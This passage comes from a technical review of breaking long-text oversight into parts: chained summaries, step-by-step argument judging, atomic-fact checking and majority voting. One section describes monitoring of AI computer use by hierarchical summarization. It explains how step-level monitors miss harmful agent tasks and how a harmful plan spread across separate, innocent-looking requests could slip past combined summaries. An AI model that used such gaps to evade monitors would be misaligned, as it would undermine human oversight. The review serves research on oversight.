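The remaining claims were only partly supported or impossible to verify. Claude 3 Opus was clearly the most faithful, but the books averaged 121,000 tokens, so it read most of them in one piece. Its lead could come from a better model, less splitting or both. Results from the two versions of GPT-4 suggest that longer sections alone do not make summaries more faithful. GPT-4 Turbo read about 50 times as much text at once as the other version and had the same share of faithful claims, but it made more outright errors and omissions. The two are different models,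 though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of section length.

Omissions remained common even in the most faithful summaries. Readers faulted between a third and two thirds of each model's summaries for leaving out key events. The two models with long sections also tended to give too much space to the end of the book.

### Errors that need the whole book to detect

Kim, Chang and colleagues analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims. The books directly contradicted 37% of them, but refuting 50% required indirect reasoning. One summary said that a character's mother discovers a theft and confronts the thief. The reader rejected this because the confrontation never happens, which no single passage can establish. Another summary called a novel non-linear when it is largely linear. High-level claims like this made up 11% of the errors. One reader said that only the whole book would be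 an accurate citation for a claim about writing style.

The researchers also tested whether models could do this checking, using 723 claims from seven of the books. Of these claims, 69 were unfaithful. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses errors or raises false alarms.

| Checker | What it read besides the claim | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
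| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by the human reader | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by the human reader | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nothing | 0.17 |

The result for the quotations is the most relevant to split-up supervision. Readers who knew the book had picked the quotations as evidence, but these were often too short for a checker that had not read the book to settle the question. Even with the whole book, the best checker was too unreliable to replace the readers.

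These models date from 2023 and 2024. *LongNovel* (2026) provides a newer test, with 600 summaries of passages that are 16,000 to about 100,000 tokens long. Half of the summaries contain errors. The researchers found that the task was still challenging for models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. Models had made some of the errors naturally, and the researchers had planted others in summaries written by people. The two kinds of error may not be equally hard to find.

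### When the model can read everything

Models can now often read a whole book without it being split up. For *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), researchers gave models entire novels, the longest being *The Count of Monte Cristo* at close to 600,000 tokens. This raises the question of whether summarising a book in parts gives a worse summary than having a model read it all at once.

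In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested merging and updating on texts that GPT-4o could easily read whole. The texts came from five collections, with average lengths from 800 to 7,600 words, and each consisted of five or ten documents or five sections of one paper. The researchers hoped that splitting the texts would correct models' known tendency to summarise the middle of a long input less faithfully than its beginning and end. Instead, both methods gave less faithful summaries than a single pass in all five collections. With updating, GPT-4o tended either to keep its existing summary or to focus on the newest document, so it still covered the middle poorly.

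The measurements behind this result are more reliable for some kinds of text than for others. A small model called MiniCheck compared each sentence of a summary with one document at a time and kept the best match. Wan and colleagues had tested this method against human judgements, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The method scored 85% on medical papers, but only 62% on arXiv papers, 57% on one news collection and 49% on another, so the finding for medical papers deserves the most weight. Checking one document at a time can also misjudge sentences that draw on several documents. A sentence such as "three of the five studies found no effect" may be true although no single document supports it, and a merged summary may well contain more of these. Wan and colleagues add that they did not carefully tune their prompts.

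*Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, 2025) used much larger inputs, with about 100 documents per set. It compared reading the full set, merging, updating, and retrieval, in which the model reads only the most relevant documents, up to 32,000 tokens. The automatic score measures how many facts a summary shares with a reference summary, so it tests content selection, not faithfulness. The scores for Llama 3.1 70B, out of 100, are as follows.

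| Collection | Full set | Retrieval | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial documents with a question to answer | 31.1 | 36.3 | 17.3 | 19.7 |
| News articles about one event | 31.1 | 30.5 | 27.1 | 24.2 |
| Earlier news as background to an event | 16.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 | 11.1 |

The three other models gave broadly similar results. Splitting harmed the summaries most where the documents were artificial and the summary had to answer a specific question. It did much less harm on ordinary news, where many articles repeat the important facts. Pratapa himself compared 62 sets of summaries from the first collection without knowing which method had produced each one. He rated the merged summary worst 44 times, and the summary made from all the documents at once worst 10 times.

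The best intermediate summary usually contained more of the reference facts than either the final summary or the one made from the full set, so the models had lost information they had already found. As summaries moved up the tree, they became more abstract and lost names and numbers. With updating, material from later, unimportant documents replaced earlier findings. The comparison somewhat favours the intermediate summaries, because the researchers used the reference to pick the best of many, which no merging model could do. Shorter final summaries do not explain the loss. One model, Jamba 1.5 Mini, wrote merged summaries of 211 words for the first collection, nearly twice as long as its summaries from the full set, but they contained fewer of the reference facts.

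### Why the comparisons disagree

Xu and colleagues had found the opposite for summaries. In their experiment, Llama 3.1 70B summarised a text of 128,000 tokens better when it read the text in parts.

| Study | Length of input | What merging competed with | Measure | Merging did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 190,000 tokens on average | Updating | Coherence | Better with short sections, about the same with long ones |
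| Wan and colleagues | 800 to 7,600 words | The whole text | Faithfulness, by MiniCheck | Worse |
| Pratapa and Mitamura | Up to 128,000 tokens | The whole input, shortened if necessary | Facts shared with a reference | Worse |
| Xu and colleagues | 128,000 tokens | The whole text | Words shared with a reference | Better |

The first row is consistent with the others, since merging can beat updating and still do worse than reading the whole text at once. A good coherence score is also compatible with a poor faithfulness score. Text length explains part of the remaining disagreement. GPT-4o reads a few thousand words well, so in the experiments by Wan and colleagues, splitting the text could offer little benefit and could still lose context.

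The last two rows are harder to reconcile, because both studies used Llama 3.1 70B on inputs of similar length. Xu and colleagues had a planner write separate instructions for the parts and the merge, and reported the best score from several section lengths. Pratapa and Mitamura used one plain prompt at every step and merged repeatedly. They also tried longer sections, up to 32,000 tokens, with little benefit, so section length alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results. The studies also used different texts and measures, and neither isolates the cause.

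The "whole text" in these comparisons was not always complete. Sets in the background collection average about 190,000 words, more than the models could take in, so Pratapa and Mitamura cut every set to 128,000 tokens for all methods. This made the comparison fair for that amount of text, but it also removed the main advantage of splitting, which is that a tree can cover documents that a single pass has to leave out.

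### What one summary loses

A model loses some information the first time it shortens a text. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: from a stated group to people in general, from past to present tense, and from a finding to a recommendation.

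In one case, a trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and its claim of safety went beyond the conclusion it summarised.

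Twenty of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion of this kind, as did 31 of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 of those by ChatGPT-4o and 89 of those by Llama 3.3 70B. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies mostly increased the number. It rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 100 full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts.

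Not all these changes are serious. "Coffee did not increase extra heartbeats" and "coffee does not increase extra heartbeats" differ only in tense, and a reader may take them the same way. For the older models, in every condition, the same number of summaries became broad as switched from past to present tense, so the change in tense may account for much of the measured effect. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, with exceptions such as ChatGPT-4.5, but even the newest models tested date from early 2025.

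In a task tree, a missing qualifier can also hide a conflict between two parts of the text. If one leaf summary omits that a drug trial lasted 26 weeks, and another reports that patients take the drug for ten years, whoever merges the summaries cannot notice the mismatch.

### Summaries of summaries

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied repeated retelling in 1932, in experiments he called serial reproduction. As a story passed from person to person, it became simpler and its meaning shifted. In *Who Remembers What?*, Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025) applied his method to people and language models. Their dataset, TransTrace, contains 700 chains of summaries that start from more than 200 paragraphs of news, law, medicine and science. In the main chains, five people or five calls to a model each wrote a summary of 50 to 60 words, seeing only the previous one.

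An automatic test estimated how likely the original paragraph was to imply each summary. The average was 0.46 for the human chains and between 0.66 and 0.82 for the five models. Human chains also changed most from one step to the next. According to the paper's conclusion, chains of models drift most and human chains are more stable, but its results table shows the opposite.

These numbers are averages over the whole chain, so they do not show whether errors built up gradually or arose mostly in the first summary. Acharjee and colleagues also report that chains mixing people and models did better than either alone. But the mixed chains had two steps instead of five, and one model-only chain scored slightly higher than both mixed chains on the same test. Every summary after the first is also about as long as its input, so the chains mostly test rewriting, whereas a merge in a task tree has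 to discard most of its input.

Rewriting alone does not always make a text steadily worse. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), models rephrased sentences 50 times in a row. Some chains kept drifting, while others soon alternated between a few nearly identical versions. The effect of rewriting also depends on what the text is used for. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), researchers had a model rephrase medical notes five times and trained other models on each version. Predictions of whether a patient would return to hospital stayed about as good throughout, but the assignment of diagnosis codes, which depends on fine detail, got gradually worse.

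Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, most clearly separates the effects of one compression from those of many. The experiment tested six recent models on 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything, or a chain of eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight plays, the chain did as well as the single agent had after about four.

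Most of the chain's loss came from writing notes based on earlier notes. When Liu let each writer read the full record of all earlier games before writing a note of the usual length, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it had lost most, although a weaker model benefited less. For the model GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of a game's rules that the notes stated correctly rose from 24% to 47%. The 300-character limit was not the main problem, since a note of that length can state all the rules of any of the games. The change of agent was not the main problem either, because a chain whose members received the complete record did as well as the single agent.

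For each model, the loss was small in games that it could work out within two attempts and largest in those at the edge of its ability, so stronger models had the same trouble in harder games. Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured list made little difference. Liu's agents had to discover rules that no single game revealed, which is harder than passing on facts stated in a text. A summary of a novel's plot may survive repeated merging better than these notes did, but a theme or a slow change in a character has to be worked out from many chapters in much the same way.

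## Judging a piece of work one part at a time

An overseer can avoid a chain of summaries by having one model read the whole text and write the answer, then splitting up only the work of judging that answer. The model that writes the answer has all the context, but the judges do not.

Ought made this switch in March 2019 and gives its reasons in *What we do and why* (2019). If an expert or a trained model can already answer well, rebuilding that ability out of small pieces gains little. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a completed Sudoku. Producing answers in parts had also required enormous trees for any interesting question. Finally, a verdict can serve directly as a reward, while records of people producing answers give a model examples to imitate but don't measure how bad a departure from them is.

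In the first experiments of the new kind, a judge had to decide what an album reviewer thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters, or about 100 words. Two experts who had read the whole review each gave an answer, one honest and the other wrong but plausible. The judge could ask them up to six questions before choosing, and the experts could lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations. Each question started a new round, in which a different judge chose between the experts' two answers to it. A branch of questions ended only when a judge chose without asking anything.

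Ought failed to show that judges reliably picked the honest answer. Many of the participants' tactics suited only this game, and even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes. The trees were still too large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer at the root. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest.

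### One step of an argument per judge

For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought had experts write out each argument in advance, so that its tree could not keep growing. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The same expert then argued for the claim, whether they believed it or not, using a few subclaims and supporting each with quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

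Each judge saw only one step and did not see the review. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure rejected the whole claim if their combined estimate for any step was too low. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the entire exchange before choosing a winner.

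Ought calls this version depth 2. At depth 1, quotations support the main claim directly, without subclaims, and at depth 0 the judge sees only the claim. The analysis covers 49 argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgements in total. The published counts for depths 0 and 1 include two more claims.

| Depth | What supported the main claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
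|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | Quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Subclaims with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, barely below the result at depth 0. When participants guessed from the claim alone, they got 20 of 51 right, so the judges had no useful prior knowledge and the improvement at depths 1 and 2 came from the arguments. At depth 2 the procedure accepted only one false claim, the kind of error Ought most wanted to avoid, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones.

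The accuracy figures are probably too high, because Ought chose two settings after seeing the data: which percentile of the judges' estimates counted as the verdict on a step, and how high that verdict had to be. Ought fitted both separately at each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true. The best fit at depth 2 was the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so even the most sceptical judge of each step had to give it about 23% or more. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy at depth 2 was only 0.55.

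The results also do not show a difference in accuracy between depths 1 and 2. The procedure was right about 33 of 51 claims at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. Some judges at depth 2 also had more text to work from. This matters because the method can extend to books only if deeper trees can settle questions that shallow ones cannot.

In some ways the test was easy. Ought's staff wrote the claims and arguments, with instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. The reviews were about a page long, and the claims stayed close to the text. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought asked them to report when this had influenced a judgement and excluded the judgements they reported.

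### The cost of rejecting any weak step

Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would reliably settle a larger set of claims. The rule that one weak step is enough to reject a claim makes this harder. If every claim rests on three subclaims, judges must assess four steps in a depth-2 tree and 121 in a depth-5 tree. Suppose that judges accept a sound step 99% of the time, independently of the other steps. A true claim with a sound argument then passes 96% of the time at depth 2, but only 30% of the time at depth 5. If judges accepted 99.9% of sound steps, the claim would pass 89% of the time at depth 5.

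The experiment was far from either level. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the setting that Ought used to study individual mistakes, half of the true claims failed. For trees of about four steps, that corresponds to accepting roughly 85% of steps. In eight of the twelve failures, the experts had contributed substantially by choosing an unclear claim or building a poor argument. Larger trees might have simpler steps that are easier to judge.

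The rule has the opposite effect on false claims, because the judges need to catch only one bad step. But a deeper tree does not necessarily give them more chances to do so, because a dishonest argument can consist of 120 sound steps and one bad one. Its writer will put the bad step where judges are least likely to notice it.

### What the judges missed

The judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read. The average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even those whose claims the experts considered false. The weakest steps were more informative, since nine trees for false claims contained a step with a 25th-percentile estimate below 25%, compared with one tree for a true claim.

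With the setting used to study mistakes, the procedure accepted nine false claims. In eight cases, the judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Together these seem to establish the claim, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and a quotation cannot show that evidence is missing.

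In other cases, a quotation pointed the wrong way once it was separated from the review. Ought describes the pattern with two probabilities. Let *S* be a false claim, *q* a quotation that supports it and *t* the whole review. A reader who sees only the quotation finds the claim likely, while a reader of the whole review does not:

*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as "about slumming brats". Both descriptions fit teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Other remarks in the review suggested this, including one that a member of the group had finished college.

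The second expert had 200 characters for a rebuttal, about 4% of a typical 5,000-character review. In some cases a 300-character quotation would have been enough, but in others the relevant remarks were spread over the whole text. To lower a judge's probability for the claim from 0.6 to 0.1, the missing context has to reduce the odds from 3 to 2 down to 1 to 9, a factor of 13.5. If each remark halves the odds, a judge who sees one remark still considers the claim 43% likely, and it takes four to bring the probability below 10%.

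The second expert was hindered by both the 200-character limit and the rule that rebuttals could only quote the review. "They are adults, and one has finished college" would have fit within the limit, but it was not a quotation. The rule existed because a judge who cannot see the review can trust quotations from it but not descriptions of it. Ought suggested letting rebuttals make claims, each supported by quotations and open to further rebuttal. Several judges could then examine the scattered remarks separately, in a larger tree.

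Some true claims failed for a similar reason. One review described a woman named Ruth who endures a racist at work, a man revving a smoky pickup truck in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The passage as a whole suggests the film is good, but no single sentence states this. Here the expert arguing for the claim could not reproduce the paragraph's effect with a few short quotations.

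### Scoring separate facts

Language models can judge thousands of parts at little cost, and the most common automatic check on long texts works this way. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, divided biographies into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. "Ada Bell, a Welsh chemist, was born in 1901" becomes three: she was Welsh, she was a chemist, and she was born in 1901. The checker looks for each fact in a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia, and the score is a simple proportion:

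FActScore = number of supported facts / total number of facts

Checking each fact separately allows partial credit, which a single verdict on a whole sentence does not. In biographies written by the version of ChatGPT available at the time, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Min and colleagues first paid people to check the facts, at about $4 per biography, and then built an automatic checker that estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%.

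The score rests on three assumptions: that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. It also ignores omissions, so a biography of a banker that leaves out a conviction for fraud can still score 100%.

Missing evidence is a problem here too. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported in biographies by PerplexityAI, a system with a search engine. Seven could be identified as errors only by reading an entire Wikipedia page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true, such as a role in a film.

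Dividing a sentence can also change its meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding the overseas departments. Shortening it to "France has a population of 64.5 million" drops the date and the exclusion, which a checker needs. But if the sentence is kept whole, one wrong year makes the entire claim false. The paper's method keeps the central fact and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers, so the checker sees everything together but can mark each piece right or wrong separately.

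They tested this on short claims that came with the evidence needed to check them. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for two sizes of the model Qwen3.5.

| How the model checked a claim | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Facts with qualifiers | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| Separate sentences that keep their context | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| Bare three-part facts | 81.1 | 81.5 |

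Qualifiers helped, but checking the whole claim at once worked best. Splitting did worse mainly because, as in the film experiment, one rejected part was enough to reject a claim that the evidence supported. Liu and colleagues point out that this test favours undivided checking. If the checker had to find its own evidence, searching for smaller facts might lead it to better passages. Some of the apparent mistakes also came from faulty labels in the test data.

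*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature for when splitting a claim into atomic facts preserves its truth. It adds that even a split that preserves truth may change what a reader would infer from the text.

### True facts in a false story

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found texts that were false as a whole even though every fact in them was true. In one example, a model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of an American football figure with the same name. The biography described no real person, but it scored 100% because Wikipedia supports both statements.

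To see how often this happens, they collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia and had models write biographies from search results. Their corrected score, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks the whole group against the page of the person who fits best. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

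| Model | Facts checked separately | Facts checked by person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

The correction reversed the order of the last two models. Llama copied more faithfully from the search results, which raised its ordinary score, but it was worse at telling people apart. A developer who used the ordinary score for training would have rewarded faithful copying that mixed people up. An automatic version of the corrected score ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, but the gap between Llama's ordinary and corrected scores was only 9 percentage points, compared with 16 when annotators did the scoring.

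In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) studied false stories made by reordering events. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and later she goes out with John. If a text mentions the outing first, the same facts suggest that the outing provoked the violence.

They took 1,303 summaries of television scripts and literary texts, and had GPT-4o mini break each into events. They shuffled these events to four different degrees, and the model wrote a new summary that presented the false order as the real one. In the easiest version, 80% to 90% of pairs of events were in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5% to 15% were. They tested whether an evaluator with access to the source would score the correct summary higher than the false one. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct summary scored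 higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Evaluator | What it checks against the source | Easiest | Hardest | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Each atomic fact | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Each sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | Each fact and the order of events | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

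DoveScore is their proposed fix. It separates events from descriptions, whose order does not matter, and checks both kinds of fact. It then sorts the correct events twice, once by when they happen in the source and once by when they happen in the summary, and calculates the share of pairs on which the two orders agree. The score is

*α* · *S*ₑ · *S*ₒ + (1 − *α*) · *S*_d

where *α* is the share of facts that are events, *S*ₑ and *S*_d are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, and *S*ₒ is the agreement in order. Take a summary with eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but with half the pairs of events in the wrong order. Its FActScore is 1, and its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

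FActScore, DoveScore and the whole-summary judgment all used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and none of them did well. DoveScore was clearly better than FActScore but only about one point better than having the same model judge the whole summary. A current model might do much better at judging the whole summary, but it could not fix FActScore, because even a perfect checker will find every atomic fact true as long as those facts leave out the order of events.

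Each fix restores only one relation between facts, either who they are about or when they happened. Neither would catch the error in Chiang and Lee's example, a sentence saying that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. An evaluator could check every pair of facts for false connections, but a ChatGPT biography in the study by Min and colleagues had about 35 facts, which makes 595 pairs. Checking pairs could also still miss misleading impressions that depend on three or more facts.

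Checking relations between the stated facts still does not reveal what a text has left out. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a test of how well models detect accounting fraud, gives the example of a company that attributes its growth to customer demand without mentioning that it recorded revenue early and gave buyers unusually long to pay. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between models, found that true facts from a news article can mislead readers once caveats or counterevidence have dropped out. To catch either kind of omission, someone has to look in the source for what the text should have included.

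### When summaries reveal a pattern

Summaries of many records can reveal problems that are hidden when each part is judged separately. In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A single request for Claude to click a button on a website doesn't show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

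Monitoring systems usually score each interaction by how harmful it looks. Adding up these scores does little to help detect a click farm, because each click looks harmless. A similar problem arose in Chu and Shen's experiment, where separate probabilities did not show whether two connectors matched.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's alternative. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened. A second summary describes the overall pattern across hundreds of these, usually from one user. It also includes a level of harm and cites typical interactions, so a human reviewer can check the originals.

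This is the same kind of tree that lost so much in the book experiment, but here the summariser knows in advance what sort of thing to look for. A click farm also produces the same evidence again and again, so the pattern still shows even if some summaries are poor. Hundreds of full interactions would not fit into the model's context window, so reading everything at once is not a realistic alternative.

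Leaving out detail can even reveal patterns. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for finding misbehaviour by AI agents, summarises each action by its general purpose before grouping similar ones. Two agents' searches for a function in different codebases then fall into the same group, whereas grouping by raw text would have separated them because the names in the code differ. In its tests, these summaries made finding misbehaviour more efficient.

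Sumers and colleagues report that human raters found 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% of them complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover. The worst behaviour it found, apart from that of known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam.

These percentages apply only to the first level. The raters compared each summary with its own interaction, so they could not tell whether the summary had kept a detail that mattered only in combination with another interaction. Sumers and colleagues say the quality of the combined summaries is harder to measure. They call these summaries highly reliable in practice and measured how well the harm levels matched human verdicts, but they published no figures.

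The review procedure would also make missed cases hard to count. A reviewer read the combined summary and then read the original interactions only if the summary suggested a violation. If the summary made a harmful user look innocent, the reviewer had no reason to look further. Sumers and colleagues describe the work as early research and use it alongside ordinary classifiers.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the method independently in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They had agents carry out harmful tasks on a computer, such as disabling a firewall, while other models monitored the actions. Individual actions were often ambiguous. A monitor that saw only the commands for copying some pictures to another folder judged them harmless, although the agent was preparing to steal the pictures. Monitors that judged step by step typically caught 65% to 85% of the harmful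 tasks. Summarising the steps and then the summaries improved detection by up to 13%, and the stronger of two monitoring models improved more. Tian and colleagues still considered monitoring unreliable. Their measure counts only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%, and it does not show how many false alarms came with the improvement.

Neither study tested the hardest case for this method, a harmful plan whose parts each occur once and look ordinary. Suppose a user asks Claude in March to find out when a certain warehouse is unguarded, among questions about many other warehouses, and in June asks it to book a van for one of the unguarded hours. Each summary could be accurate and reasonably omit the exact time. The combined summary would then describe someone who works in logistics, without connecting the van to the unguarded warehouse.

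## Repetition, voting and debate as remedies for errors

The simplest remedy for a random mistake is to do the same step several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model gets a step right with probability 0.9, and its attempts succeed or fail independently. A majority of three attempts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

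Taking a majority vote of three attempts cuts the error rate per step from 10% to 2.8%, which is still far too high for a long chain. The model completes 100 steps without a mistake about 0.003% of the time with one attempt per step, and about 6% of the time with voting.

| Votes per step | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
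| 5 | 0.86% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 76% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 91% |

Each extra pair of votes divides the error rate by roughly three, so the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 90% chance that a chain has no errors, each step needs nine votes if there are 100 steps, 19 if there are 10,000, and 27 if there are a million.

These gains depend on the attempts making errors independently. If every attempt makes the same mistake on 5% of steps, perhaps because the page is badly scanned, no number of votes can make a step right more than 95% of the time. A chain of 100 steps then succeeds at most 0.6% of the time, a tenth of the rate with three independent votes. A developer who measures only single attempts will not notice the difference, because they can be right 90% of the time whether or not their errors are independent.

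Voting can reduce accuracy, because it favors the model's most likely answer even when that answer is wrong. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a majority vote over three answers is right 35% of the time, and a vote over nine is right 27% of the time.

### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in 1956 how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components, including the components that count the votes. If each of three independent inputs is wrong with probability η, and the component that takes the majority errs with probability ε, its output is wrong with probability

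ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε at 1%, an initial error rate of 10% falls to 3.7% after one round of voting and 1.4% after two, then levels off just above 1%. If ε is one sixth or more, the error rate approaches 50% as voting is repeated. In work with text, a person or model counts the votes by deciding which answers agree, which can be difficult.

Paul Christiano applied the same idea to iterated amplification in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. A team of ten agents that each go badly wrong 1% of the time will contain a bad one about 10% of the time, so every round of amplification makes the system more capable but less reliable. He proposed following each round with a step that restores reliability. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each then votes for all the proposals it approves of. If each agent fails with probability ε, two of the three fail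 together only about 3ε² of the time. When only one fails, which is more common, the other two have to recognise each other's proposals as good.

The gain outweighs the loss only if the failure rate starts low enough. If voting reduces a failure rate of ε to 3ε² and a team of ten then multiplies it by ten, a full round turns ε into 30ε², which is an improvement only if ε is below about one in 30. A failure rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two, but a rate of 5% rises to about 7% after one.

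Christiano saw several ways agents differ from von Neumann's components. There may be no single correct answer for them to agree on. If an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and comparing the answers does not reveal the bad one, no vote can bring the error rate below 1%. When a plan takes many steps, a group that adopts one agent's first move may depend on that agent to carry out the rest, so the agents should agree on the plan as well as the move. A bad agent that is much more capable than the other two could sway them. Discussion also takes time that each agent could have spent on the problem.

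### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues shows how much voting can achieve under suitable conditions. In each call, their system, MAKER, gave the model the previous move, the position of all 20 disks and a procedure with two rules. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new position, which became the input to the next step.

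MAKER did not fix the number of votes in advance. It kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other, so it spent few calls on easy steps and more on disputed ones. If a single call is right with probability *p* and all wrong calls agree on one rival answer, which is the worst case, the winner is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The table applies this formula to the puzzle's 1,048,575 moves, with a target of a 95% chance that every move is right.

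| Error rate of one call | Lead needed (*k*) | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

The lead in votes that an answer needs grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. At an error rate of 1%, a puzzle with 30 disks takes about a thousand times as many moves as one with 20, but would need a lead of six votes instead of four.

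This result depends on each call producing only one move. If each call produced a block of moves, two calls would have to agree on the entire block for their votes to count together, and long blocks usually contain mistakes. With an error rate of 1% per move, the cost formula implies that blocks of 100 moves would double the total cost and blocks of 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

Meyerson and colleagues chose their model by the expected cost of the whole run, which took more than three million calls. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, made the fewest errors per step. But they used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, because it was accurate enough for a lead of three votes to suffice and saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

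MAKER also treated excessive length and incorrect formatting as signs of error. It discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and generated a new one. Short answers were wrong roughly once in 1,000 times, but answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about once in ten, often because the model had become confused and was repeating its reasoning. Discarded answers were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that separate attempts shared fewer mistakes.

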